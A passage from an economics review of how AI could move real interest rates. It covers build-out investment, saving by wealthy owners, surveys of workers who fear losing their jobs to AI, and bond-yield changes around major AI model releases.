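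The possibility of extinction makes AI shares less valuable as insurance. If one singularity in five killed everyone, the shares would cost 20.5 times their dividends instead of 26.5, and the safe rate would fall only to 11.1 percent instead of 10.4.

Chen also considers taxing AI owners after a singularity and giving the proceeds to the household. With a 20 percent tax and a tenth of the revenue wasted, the household would consume almost exactly as much as before the singularity. If investors were confident that the government would do this, the safe rate would stay at about 12.8 percent.

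## Could rates rise first and fall later?

The models so far differ on whether AI raises or lowers the safe rate, but it could raise the rate first and lower it later. Companies have to pay for data centres before the AI in them earns much, so while they build, they compete for savings and push the real rate up. Once the AI is running, more of national income may go to the people who own it. Owners tend to save more of their income than workers do, and their extra saving could push the rate below where it started.

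Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook described this sequence in a speech, *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel* (2026). She said that AI investment may already have lifted the neutral rate above its pre-pandemic level. She added that this increase could reverse once the productivity gains arrive, or if well-off consumers end up with a larger share of income.

### The cost of building

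The five companies whose investment Wachter and Wachter studied may spend close to $1 trillion on data centres in 2027, according to the Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026). That would be nearly a fifth of all private investment in the United States, which is about $5.5 trillion a year.

Total investment, though, has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing investment has fallen while spending on data centres has grown. Data centres may still have pushed up interest rates. If people don't save more, rates have to rise until others invest less, and housebuilders are very sensitive to borrowing costs. But the Fed has also kept rates high to fight inflation, which would have hurt housing even without the data centres.

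Rachel estimates that extra government borrowing worth 50 percent of GDP raises the real rate by about 0.6 points. The five companies' four-year total of $2.45 trillion is about 8 percent of a year's American GDP. If data centres draw on savings as government debt does, they would add only roughly a tenth of a point. That figure assumes households have had time to adjust their wealth, so the effect during construction could be larger.

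AI also raises spending through share prices. The S&P 500 rose by 80 percent between November 2022 and late July 2026. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that people spend about 3 cents a year for each extra dollar of share wealth, which would add between half a percent and 1 percent of GDP to consumption. The richest tenth of households own almost 90 percent of the shares, so they probably do most of this spending.

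Fed officials mostly expect upward pressure on rates for now. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said that lasting gains in productivity growth would probably raise the neutral rate, at least temporarily (The Star, *Fed sees AI lifting neutral interest rate*, 2026).

### Workers who spend and owners who save

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), a working paper from Universitat Pompeu Fabra, models the economy after the AI build-out. In the model, nine in ten people are workers, who spend everything they earn. The rest are capitalists, who own all the machines and can trade bonds. They value wealth for its own sake and save more of each extra dollar as they get richer. AI arrives as a surprise, but from then on everyone foresees the future correctly, so nobody faces any risk.

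In this model, machines do 40 percent of the economy's tasks before AI. AI raises this to 43 percent, closing half of the remaining gap each year. Capital's share of income equals the share of tasks that machines do, so three dollars in every hundred of income move from workers to owners of capital. Output eventually rises by 10 percent.

To produce that much, the economy needs about 23 percent more machines. Firms want them at once but can only build them gradually, so the return on capital jumps. The table shows the model's path under the paper's settings, assuming the central bank keeps everyone employed. Bonds pay less than machines because people value being able to sell bonds easily.

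| Time since automation began | Return on capital | Neutral rate on bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Second year | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| After 10 years | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| After 20 years | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Long run | 4.7% | −0.4% |

The return ends up lower because the owners would otherwise spend too little. If it stayed at 5.5 percent, they would receive 23 percent more income from their machines but would want to spend only about 4 percent more. Some of what the economy could produce would go unsold, so the return has to fall until the owners are willing to spend more.

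In this scenario, workers' pay drops by about 2 percent in the first year, when machines take over tasks but have hardly raised output yet. In the long run, pay is 4.5 percent higher than before. Workers' spending is weak only compared with what the economy can now produce.

The early rise is less certain than the later fall. If firms find it very costly to expand investment quickly, the building boom is too small to lift the neutral rate, which falls from the start. Fornaro and Wolf assume no such costs because spending on AI in the United States is growing so fast.

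The first years also bring inflation. Keeping everyone employed requires real wages to fall, but employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise by about 2 percent in the first year. To prevent this inflation, a central bank would have to raise rates further and accept some unemployment.

### When the rate cannot fall far enough

Central banks cannot push their interest rate much below zero, because savers could hold cash instead. Economists call this limit the zero lower bound. Without it, the neutral rate in the table would turn negative after a little over twenty years. The limit leaves the central bank's rate stuck at zero when the economy needs a lower one. People then buy less than the economy can produce, some workers lose their jobs, and firms that expect weak sales invest less.

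Fornaro and Wolf also consider what happens if the central bank does not respond and keeps the real return at 5.5 percent. Workers spend all their wages, so owners must consume or invest the rest of output. At an unchanged return, owners want to spend and invest the same 40 as before, when output was 100. But the part of output left for owners is now 43 percent, so output has to fall to 93 for that part to equal 40. By the model's employment formula, about 13 percent of jobs would disappear. Firms automate because it benefits each of them individually, but when they all do it, they reduce their own customers' incomes.

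This danger is probably further away than the simulation suggests. The paper puts the floor at a real rate of zero, but most central banks aim for 2 percent inflation. At that inflation rate, a policy rate of zero means a real rate of minus 2 percent. With the paper's other settings unchanged, the neutral rate would fall that far only if capital's share of income rose from 40 to about 50 percent. Some models in earlier sections have shifts that large, but a rise of three points would not be enough.

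The paper does not predict a slump. AI could also raise long-run growth, which the model leaves out, and this might lead owners to spend and invest more. Governments could support the neutral rate by subsidising employment and taxing owners to pay for it, because this would return income to people who spend it.

### A boom that leaves a low rate behind

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, gets the same sequence from share prices. AI capital does work that people used to do, and its earnings go to capitalists. Workers own nothing and spend their wages. As in the Pompeu Fabra model, capitalists enjoy wealth itself, so the richer they are, the lower the return they will accept. In the long run the interest rate is

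r = ρ / (1 + θW),

where ρ is impatience, W is the capitalists' wealth, and θ measures how much they enjoy holding it.

This economy can settle in two places. In one, there is little capital, AI does almost no work and the interest rate is fairly high. In the other, there is much more capital, and its owners are rich enough to keep holding it at a low return. The settings behind the figures in the June 2026 version, which Caballero calls illustrative, give these values:

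| | Little capital | Much capital |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1.15 | 1.51 |
| Output | 0.314 | 0.346 |
| Workers' share of income | 67% | 62% |
| Interest rate | 3.0% | 2.6% |

Moving the economy from the first state to the second takes a period of excessive optimism. Investors who judged returns correctly would never make the move, because they would have to pay high prices for capital for years while its earnings did not justify them. In the optimistic period, investors come to believe that capital earns an extra return, so share prices rise and firms invest more. Capitalists fund this investment by cutting their own consumption. Because they consume unusually little now and expect to consume more later, the Euler equation implies a high interest rate.

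The extra return never arrives, so the optimism fades. If firms have installed enough capital by then, share prices fall, but the capital stays and the economy moves on to the low-rate state. If the optimism fades too early, prices crash and the economy drifts back to its original 3.0 percent rate. A formula in the July version implies that, with these settings, believing in an extra return of 0.3 percentage points a year is enough to reach the low-rate state, provided the belief doesn't fade too soon.

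In Caballero's model, capitalists consume less during the boom. That doesn't fit the United States so far, where McKay's estimate implies that rich people are spending more because their shares have gone up. Both patterns are consistent with high interest rates now. But if owners spend their gains, there is less saving to pay for investment, and the economy may not build enough to reach the low rate.

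### A fall without fear

Nobody in either model saves as a precaution. Wages in Caballero's model never drop below their starting level and are about 3 percent higher in the high-capital state, so workers have no wage loss to fear, yet the interest rate still falls. If the real rate drops some years into an AI boom, the cause could be workers saving out of fear or rich owners saving because they have more money than they want to spend. The economists Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi have called the latter the "saving glut of the rich".

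Suppose an economy produces 100. Workers receive 60 and save 5 percent of it, and owners receive 40 and save 40 percent. Total saving is 3 plus 16, or 19. AI then moves 10 from workers to owners, and each group still saves the same share of its income. Workers now save 2.5 and owners save 20, so total saving is 22.5. Saving rises by 3.5 even though average income is the same and nobody fears losing a job.

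Whether this lowers the return on capital depends on how much firms want to borrow. If machines have taken over workers' tasks, firms need more machines, which pushes the return up. The table is for an economy with no growth and uses Aiyagari's depreciation rate of 8 percent a year.

| | Total saving | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 19 | 8.8% |
| Owners gain 10 as machines take over work, same saving habits | 22.5 | 9.8% |
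| The same, but richer owners save 45% | 25 | 8.0% |
| Owners gain 10 from higher profit margins, same saving habits | 22.5 | 6.2% |

The return rises in the second row despite the extra saving, because capital's share of income has grown by a quarter and saving by less than a fifth, so machines are scarcer relative to what they can earn. The return falls in the third row because owners save a larger part of their income when they are richer. In the last row, the owners' extra income comes from charging higher prices, so firms don't need more machines and all the extra saving pushes the return down.

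So for automation to lower the long-run rate by shifting income from workers to owners, owners must not only save more than workers but also save a growing share as they get richer. In Caballero's model, when θ is zero, capitalists still do all the saving, but the long-run rate equals ρ however much capital there is.

Workers' saving may also matter more than these models allow. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study an economy in which savings out of wages fund part of automation. Rapid automation can then shrink wages and so reduce the funds for further automation. Breakaway is the point at which savings from machines and AI alone can pay for further automation. Before that point, displacing workers could make funds scarcer and so tend to raise the real interest rate.

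The later fall in rates also depends on AI lowering workers' share of income. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models AI that makes workers more productive and raises their wages. In that model, AI increases the return on every kind of capital, and returns fall when people live longer and save more for retirement.

### What the labour share suggests

American data offer some support for a link between workers' share of income and the neutral rate. From 1970 to 2000, workers received 60 to 65 percent of business income and the neutral rate was between 2.5 and 4 percent. In recent years, workers' share has been about 55 percent and the neutral rate about 1 percent. In "The R*–Labor Share Nexus" (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), Sophia Cho and John Williams of the New York Fed estimate that a neutral rate one percentage point higher goes with a labour share about 2.5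 points higher.

If that estimate also held in reverse, a three-point fall in the labour share would lower the neutral rate by a little over one point, close to the 0.9 points in the Pompeu Fabra simulation. The match is weak evidence, because the estimate measures how the interest rate affects the labour share, and Cho and Williams think that slower growth and longer lives may have lowered both. Long-term real yields have also risen since the pandemic, while the labour share has fallen to its lowest level since the Second World War, as Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) reports. Something else must have outweighed any effect of the falling share on yields.

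### Short bonds and long bonds

If investors foresaw the path of neutral rates in the Pompeu Fabra model, each bond would yield the average neutral rate over its life, ignoring the zero lower bound and the term premium. When automation began, the one-year yield would rise from 0.5 to about 1.7 percent, and the ten-year yield to about 1.3 percent. The thirty-year yield would be about 0.6 percent, almost the same as before, because low rates in later decades would offset the high rates of the boom. Chow and colleagues' baseline, by contrast, adds about three percentage points to the thirty-year rate. A thirty-year yield that hardly moves could therefore mean that investors expect no economic effect from AI, or that they expect a boom followed by a glut of saving.

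News can also move short and long yields in opposite directions. If investors learn that AI is advancing faster, they may expect more building soon, which would raise short yields, and an earlier move to the low rate, which would lower long yields. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term Treasury yields fell around major AI model releases, and Caballero interprets this as a response to news about the low-rate state at the end of the boom. Fear of displacement would also lower long yields, so the fall alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

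Short-term real yields are more useful for separating the effect of workers' fear from that of rich owners' saving. Workers who fear for their jobs start saving before they lose them, which lowers real rates now. Rich owners' saving lowers rates only after their incomes and wealth have grown, and until then AI construction keeps rates high. If AI news lowered two-year real yields along with thirty-year ones, fear would be the more likely explanation, unless the news also changed what investors expected the Federal Reserve to do.

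## Do workers who fear AI save more?

Fear of displacement lowers interest rates only if frightened workers save more, and the evidence that they do is thin and mixed. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) found that US workers who worried about losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income in the coming year. By contrast, *Threats of AI?* (Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi) found that workers in Luxembourg who felt threatened by new technology put more money into voluntary pensions.

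### How many workers are afraid

The share of workers who fear losing their jobs to technology depends on the survey question. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports a Gallup poll in which 27 percent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points in a year. For the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Anat Bracha, Rees Hagler and Jenny Tang asked a narrower question: how far, from 1 to 5, workers agreed that they were worried about losing their own job due to AI. The share answering 4 or 5, which they counted as worried, rose from 5 percent in December 2024 to just over 10 percent in December 2025.

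The worry was most common in consumer services (23 percent) and leisure services (21 percent), but it also rose among respondents with a doctorate, from zero in 2024 to 14 percent a year later. Six in ten workers expected AI to bring layoffs or fewer jobs in their industry, so many of them expected the losses to fall on other people.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, instead asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 percent. People who used AI at work put the risk at 25 percent and others at 18 percent, and fear rose with hours of use. Among users, 40 percent put the risk below 5 percent, while 10 percent put it above 50 percent. Workers reported these fears even though Hartley and colleagues found no statistically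 significant effect of AI on job postings or layoffs in the exposed occupations.

A 20 percent chance over two years is a little over 10 percent a year. In the earlier example with γ = 1, half that yearly risk was enough to cancel the effect of 5 percent growth, but the example assumed that an unlucky household permanently loses half its income. For a permanent loss of a fifth, the same formula gives a break-even risk of 30 percent a year. How much workers save should therefore depend heavily on how much income they think they would lose with their job, but these surveys asked only how likely or how worrying the job loss was.

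### What the Boston Fed study found

Chapleau and colleagues used the same two surveys as Bracha and colleagues, both from the New York Fed's monthly online Survey of Consumer Expectations, which covers about 1,300 American household heads. The researchers kept only respondents with jobs. They asked whether people expected to save a lower share of their earnings next year than this year. In December 2024, 11 percent said yes, and a year later 21 percent did.

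They then compared worried workers with others who had similar personal characteristics, finances, regions and employment. They also accounted for whether a worker's saving rate had fallen between 2023 and 2024, because some people have a run of bad luck or are pessimistic in general. The table shows how much more likely each group was to expect a lower saving rate.

| Group | Comparison group | Difference |
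|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | Not worried | about 8 points |
| Not worried, 2025 | Not worried, 2024 | 10 points |
| Worried, 2024 or 2025 | Not worried, 2024 | about 15 points |
| Worried, over 45 | Not worried, younger | 21 points |
| Not worried, could afford less than a year earlier | Not worried, could afford as much | 13 points |
| Worried, could afford less than a year earlier | Not worried, could afford as much | almost 26 points |

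Worry about AI mattered less in the second survey than in the first. In 2024, worried workers were about 15 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect a lower saving rate. By 2025 the others had become much more pessimistic, and the gap was only about 5 points. Worry about AI also explains very little of the rise from 11 to 21 percent in the share of all workers who expected to save less. The share of workers who were worried rose by about 5 points, and if worry makes 8 in every 100 of them expect to save less, that adds only 0.4 of a percentage point.

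The results are based on few people. Five percent of 1,300 is 65 and 10 percent is 130, and the actual numbers of worried workers are lower because not every household head has a job. Dividing these workers by age, sex and experience with AI leaves very small groups, and Chapleau and colleagues advise caution about some of the most detailed breakdowns.

Among worried workers, men and people over 45 were the most likely to expect to save less. Worried older workers who had used AI in their jobs were much less pessimistic about their saving than those who had not, perhaps because they had more savings or more marketable skills. Among younger workers the pattern was reversed, with worry linked to lower expected saving among those who had used AI. Worried younger women were the exception in 2025, when they were less likely than the comparison group to expect a lower saving rate. This is closer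 to what precautionary saving theory predicts.

Early retirement may partly explain the age difference. The Center for Retirement Research's *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned* (2026) predicts that AI will make workers in the more exposed jobs 9 to 16 percent more likely to leave them. A 60-year-old who expects AI to end her career early has a strong reason to save now, but she may lose her salary next year and be unable to keep saving.

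### Why worried workers might expect to save less

Chapleau and colleagues think many workers worried about AI may have been unable to save more because they were already in financial trouble or expected to be soon. In 2025, 41 percent of workers could no longer afford the same goods and services as in 2024. Of these, 35 percent expected their saving rate to fall, compared with 11 percent of other workers. The two problems also compounded each other, with AI worry raising the chance of expecting to save less by nearly another 13 points among workers who could afford less than before.

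This fits models in which households at their borrowing limit cannot save more, however worried they are. But it is probably not the whole explanation. When Chapleau and colleagues accounted for affordability, the estimated effect of AI worry became only slightly smaller and less precise, and was still about half as large as the effect of affordability.

Some of the worried workers may already have been saving as a precaution. The translator in the earlier example saves $6,700 in the first year because she may lose her clients in the second, and she saves nothing in the second year. If the New York Fed had interviewed her in December of the first year, she would have said she expected her saving rate to fall, and Chapleau and colleagues would have counted her as evidence against precautionary saving. Their adjustment for past saving doesn't solve this, because it covers the change from 2023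 to 2024 and misses a worker who began saving more in 2025.

The measure also groups people who expect to save more with those who expect to save the same. Fear could lead some workers to cut their saving and others to raise it sharply, but the measure would miss the increases, which could easily be larger in dollars than the cuts.

The survey does not count investing as saving, so a worker who stops adding to her savings account and buys shares in AI companies instead, as the household in Chen's model would like to, appears to be saving less. She is still protecting herself, but with shares rather than safe assets, so her fear would not push the safe rate down.

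Other workers may spend money on protecting their earnings. The University of Oxford's *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain* describes a survey of 18,000 workers in 16 countries, 30 percent of whom feared losing their job to technology. Those who felt at greater risk were more willing to retrain. Courses cost money and take up working hours, so a worker who retrains could save less for a while, even though retraining is a sensible way to prepare.

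Finally, people don't always do what they expect, and the question covers only the next 12 months. A ten-year bond yield depends on how much people will save over the whole decade. Someone who thinks AI will affect her occupation in 2031 may not have started saving for it yet.

### Insecure workers who do save more

The Luxembourg study measures contributions to voluntary pension plans, which are closer to behaviour. Lee and colleagues surveyed workers about the risk that AI and other advanced technologies would replace their jobs or tasks, and found that those who saw more risk saved more. Most of the effect came from the kinds of workers who typically hold less stable jobs.

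Comparing the savings of workers who fear AI with those of workers who don't would not show that the fear caused the saving. A cautious person may both worry about AI and save a lot, and someone with large savings may worry less because she could live without a job for a while. Lee and colleagues used instrumental variables to deal with this. An instrument changes how threatened a worker feels but does not otherwise affect how much she saves. A possible instrument is the spread of AI in her occupation in other countries. The second condition is hard to satisfy, because a technology that spreads through an occupation may also change its pay, which affects saving directly.

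Pension contributions are only one kind of saving. A worker who can't withdraw them until she retires can't use them to pay the rent after losing her job, so they protect her mainly against a lasting fall in income. She may also have moved the money from her bank account, which would leave her total saving unchanged.

The same person could therefore fit both the American and Luxembourg results. Someone who pays $200 a month more into a pension and $200 less into a savings account would look like a saver in the Luxembourg results, but might count as saving less in the American survey if she thinks of her pension as an investment. Luxembourg is also one of the richest countries in Europe, so its insecure workers may have more money to spare than Americans whose pay bought less than it had a year earlier.

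The cleanest evidence on job insecurity in general comes from an Italian reform unrelated to AI. The 2012 Fornero reform made it easier for firms above a certain size to dismiss workers. In *Job insecurity, savings and consumption*, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Lepinteur (2022) compared how workers' finances changed after the reform in firms above and below that size. Workers whose jobs had become less secure consumed less and saved more. Since the workers did not choose the reform, their own pessimism is unlikely to explain the result. But the reform, like past layoffs, threatened individual jobs rather than whole occupations.

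*Does artificial intelligence improve or reduce the level of regional savings?*, a preprint on Chinese cities from 2008 to 2020, reports that saving first rose with AI development and then fell. Liu's *Artificial intelligence development and household financial asset allocation* found that Chinese households in 2019 held a larger share of their wealth in financial assets where AI was more developed. Neither pattern is much evidence about fear, because places with more AI also tend to have different industries, wages and house prices, and both studies use data from before ChatGPT.

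An experiment could separate the effect of fear on saving from other influences by randomly assigning people different forecasts of job losses and then measuring how much they save. Aoki, Takada and Takahashi (2024), in *Impact of the introduction of AI technology on the employment environment*, registered an experiment that showed participants different predictions of how many jobs AI would replace, but the outcomes they listed were expected inflation, expected growth and willingness to use AI, not saving.

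### How much money the worried workers could move

Surveys count each worker equally, but the effect on interest rates depends on how much money workers save. In the model in *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (2025), when people become more cautious, wealthy households cut their spending sharply and save the difference, while households with little wealth can hardly adjust. *Employment Stability, Earnings Dynamics, and Life-Cycle Savings* (2026) reports that workers with more stable careers build up more wealth for each dollar they earn, even within narrowly defined groups. People in insecure jobs tend to have the smallest savings, although they have the most reason to save.

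It is less clear whether the workers who fear AI are poor. In the Oxford survey, lower-income workers were more likely to worry about technology. But Hartley and colleagues found more fear among people who use AI at work, and nearly half of workers earning over $200,000 use it, compared with about a fifth of those earning under $50,000. Bayraktar cites Pew Research Center figures showing average pay of $33 an hour in the jobs most exposed to AI and $20 in the least exposed. Well-paid workers can save much more when frightened, so AI could have a larger effect on saving than earlier waves of automation that threatened factory workers.

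A rough calculation suggests that the level of worry in December 2025 would lower real rates only slightly. Suppose the 10 percent of workers who were worried then earn average pay and each want to hold an extra year's pay in savings. Wages are about 60 percent of national income, so the extra savings would be worth 6 percent of GDP, or about 2 percent of all wealth at the ratio of wealth to GDP in Rachel's model. In that model, the real rate falls by one percentage point when the wealth people want to hold rises by about 25 percent.

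| Workers who want an extra year's pay | Extra wealth, share of GDP | Fall in the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (worried in the Boston Fed survey) | 6% | under 0.1 points |
| 27% (worried in the Gallup poll) | 16% | 0.2 points |
| All workers | 60% | 0.75 points |

Even these figures are generous, because a worker who saved an extra tenth of her pay would need about ten years to build that cushion. At the levels of worry reported in current surveys, the effect on interest rates would be too small to detect, even if every worried worker saved as the theory predicts.

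## What do bond yields do when AI news arrives?

Long-term bond yields, including real yields, have tended to fall around the release of major AI models. If the releases made investors expect a faster AI boom, that would tend to push yields up. Fear of job displacement is one possible reason for the fall. Few workers yet seem to be saving in case AI takes their jobs, but long-term yields also depend on how much saving investors expect in later years.

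Andrews and Farboodi have studied these movements in the most detail. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, starting with the release of ChatGPT, on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major update to its main model. They chose these four companies because their models appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes for the better of two AI answers.

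On average, Treasury yields at some maturities fell by more than 10 basis points around an AI model release and were still lower 30 trading days (about six weeks) later. The fall usually began two or three weeks before the release. Companies often let outside experts test a model early, so some of the news probably leaks. Andrews and Farboodi therefore start measuring yield changes 30 trading days before each release.

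### Separating AI news from other news

Yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI. Averaging over many releases cancels out unrelated news, as long as that news doesn't systematically arrive at the same time as the releases. But the effects of different releases can also overlap. Of the 30 releases, 16 came in 2025, and every trading day that year was within six weeks of at least one. On 8 August 2025, for example, GPT-5 had been out for one trading day, Claude Opus 4.1 for three and Grok 4 for 22. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression that treats the change in yields that day as the sum of the usual effects of a release one, three and 22 trading days earlier. This is exact only if every release has the same effect and the effects add up, but they accept it as better than ignoring the overlap.

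They then use a permutation test to check whether the falls could be luck. A computer draws 5,000 sets of fake release dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real set, and runs the same regression on each. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect on yields. The test assumes that a company was equally likely to release a model on any trading day of the year.

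That assumption may be wrong, since one company's release can prompt a rival to release sooner. The time-shift test keeps the real release dates, including their bunching, and shifts the yield history relative to them by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It assumes instead that daily changes in yields behave the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop every release after 7 July 2025, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

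The table gives p-values for both tests. The last two columns cover Treasuries and TIPS of all maturities together and correct for the fact that, with many bonds, some would look unusual by chance.

| Test, and trading days on each side of the release | 10-year Treasuries | 10-year TIPS | All bonds | All bonds, "faster" releases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, 15 days | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
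| Permutation, 30 days | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Time-shift, 15 days | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Time-shift, 30 days | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Over three weeks on each side of a release, the falls in yields are hard to attribute to chance. Over six weeks the evidence is much weaker, so we can be less sure that the falls last.

### Good news and bad news about AI

The "faster" label in the table is based on forecasts on Metaculus, where people predict when a single AI system will be able to pass a demanding conversation test, control robots and do well on a set of knowledge tests. Andrews and Farboodi compared the median forecast three weeks before each release with the one three weeks after it. The expected date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13.

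Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the date forward. Around the other 13, the changes were smaller and no different from chance at any maturity. Over three weeks on each side of a release, yields tended to fall most around the releases that brought the date forward most. The rank correlation was 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly. Over six weeks it dropped to 0.22, which is not statistically significant. The link between falling yields and earlier dates makes it hard to argue that yields fell because new models disappointed investors.

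If faster progress lowers yields, slower progress should raise them, but yields didn't rise around the "slower" releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that even these releases were good news in other ways. On another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the slower releases and 1.3 points around the faster ones. But that probability was above 95 percent by autumn 2023, so nearly all of this evidence comes from a few early releases.

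The fall in yields around the faster releases holds up in most other checks. Leaving out any single date changes little, even 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 1 both came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out two or three dates can remove the statistical significance, though yields still fall. At long maturities, the result also holds when Andrews and Farboodi control for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they draw the fake dates from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, economic data releases or Treasury auctions. When they split the sample by period, faster releases went with falling yields in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

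### Shorter windows

Bond traders usually react to news within hours, and a window of several weeks takes in a lot of other news. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, used three-day windows for 26 AI releases up to September 2025. They also corrected the release date of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from January 2025 to December 2024. Ten-year TIPS yields fell by an average of 1.3 basis points a day inside these windows, or about 97 basis points over all 75 days. The average is significant only at the 10 percent level.

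The study focused mainly on the neutral rate. It used four models to estimate the real short rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. All four remove the term premium from TIPS yields, and some also adjust for how hard the bonds are to sell. Inside the AI windows, these estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points. The market real rate for the same years, which includes the premiums, fell by about 63 basis points. Lower expected rates therefore account for between a third and a little over half of the fall in the market rate.

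PIMCO, a large bond investor, did a similar calculation in an article that Advisor Perspectives (2026) reprinted in July. It added up the changes in the same future real rate on 43 days since January 2023 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek released an important model. The rate fell by a total of about 100 basis points on those days, but rose by about 100 over the whole period. Using one of the four models in the San Francisco Fed study, PIMCO estimated that a falling term premium explains about half of the decline in long-term yields around releases.

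Christensen and Rudebusch's figures imply that this rate typically moves by about 5 basis points on a day near a release. Over 43 random days, the total move would typically be about 33 basis points in either direction, so a fall of 100 would be unusual. But PIMCO reports no test of its own, and the total depends on which releases it considered important. PIMCO also has a financial interest in its conclusion that AI may raise bond prices, because a firm that manages bonds gains customers when people believe this.

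Since real yields rose over these years, something must have pushed them up on other days, and part of that may also have been AI. Fund managers quoted in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) thought technology companies' borrowing was adding to long-term yields. Christensen and Rudebusch found that news about government deficits explains only about a fifth of the rise in the neutral rate, and they call the rest a puzzle.

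### Open and closed models

The main releases Andrews and Farboodi study are all closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) adds open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. Its sample has 24 closed and 23 open releases up to August 2025, and the open ones come mainly from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

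| Change from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year Treasury yield | down 13 to 18 basis points | up 11 to 15 |
| 30-year TIPS yield | down 7 to 10 | up 7 to 9 |

When Björkegren pools all 47 releases, the effect on bond yields is close to zero. Closed models tend to be more capable, and many open ones are Chinese, but neither difference explains the gap in yield responses between closed and open releases. Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive moved by similar amounts around both kinds of release.

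The rise in yields around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones. When Björkegren uses the median change instead of the mean, most of the rise falls within the range that random dates produce. The gap between open and closed releases holds up much better. Andrews and Farboodi's results also weaken when they add 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek.

Björkegren offers several possible explanations. Open models let ordinary companies train and run their own AI, and they may borrow to do so, which would raise yields. Investors may also think open models bring more growth or a greater risk of extinction. Or companies may release open models at times when yields tend to rise for other reasons.

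### Why the test for uncertainty misses workers' fears

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the falls with a model in which one household stands for the whole economy. They use forward rates, which are the real rates that TIPS prices imply for particular future years. The model assumes that AI's effect on growth is under way by the tenth year. The average forward rate over the n years after that is

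ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²n,

plus a part that has nothing to do with AI. Here δ is the yearly chance of an event after which money no longer matters, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, and σ² measures how unsure people are about the growth rate g.

Uncertainty about growth matters more the further ahead people look. Someone who is wrong about the growth rate by one percentage point will be wrong about consumption by about 1 percent after a year and about 10 percent after ten. Extra uncertainty should therefore lower distant forward rates the most, while lower expected growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme event, should lower all forward rates equally.

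Around the average release, forward rates for years 11 to 20 fell by about 9.8 basis points, almost uniformly across those years. At γ = 2, this means either that expected growth fell by 0.049 percentage points or that the yearly chance of an extreme event fell by 0.098 points. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that uncertainty played little part. They also show that extreme events can't be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary Treasuries and TIPS equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price, but ordinary Treasuries gained value relative to TIPS at long maturities.

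This test measures uncertainty about the whole economy's consumption, not the risk that individual households face. A worker can be sure that the economy will grow by 3 percent a year and still fear losing her job. In the notation of earlier sections, her fear adds −φ to the formula. If people expect the same displacement risk every year, φ lowers all forward rates equally. Fear of displacement would then show up in the model as lower expected growth.

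A small rise in fear at each release would be enough to explain the fall in yields. In the earlier example, where an unlucky household permanently loses half its income, yields would fall 9.8 basis points if the yearly chance of that loss rose by about 0.18 percentage points at γ = 1, or 0.04 points at γ = 2, with expected growth staying at 2 percent. The total over 30 releases is harder to believe. At γ = 1, investors would have to think that more than 5 percent of households will suffer such a loss every year, and at γ = 2 a little over 1 percent. The growth interpretation is also hard to believe, because expected growth would have had to fall by 1.47 percentage points in three years.

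Andrews and Farboodi have changed their interpretation. Their first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), covered 15 releases and found that yields fell by nearly 12 basis points. In an op-ed that October, *Bond market signals blur AI's optimistic narrative* (2025), they took this as a sign that investors doubted AI would bring lasting or widespread growth. In 2026 they conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but leave open what investors think it will do.

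### Does AI make US government debt safer?

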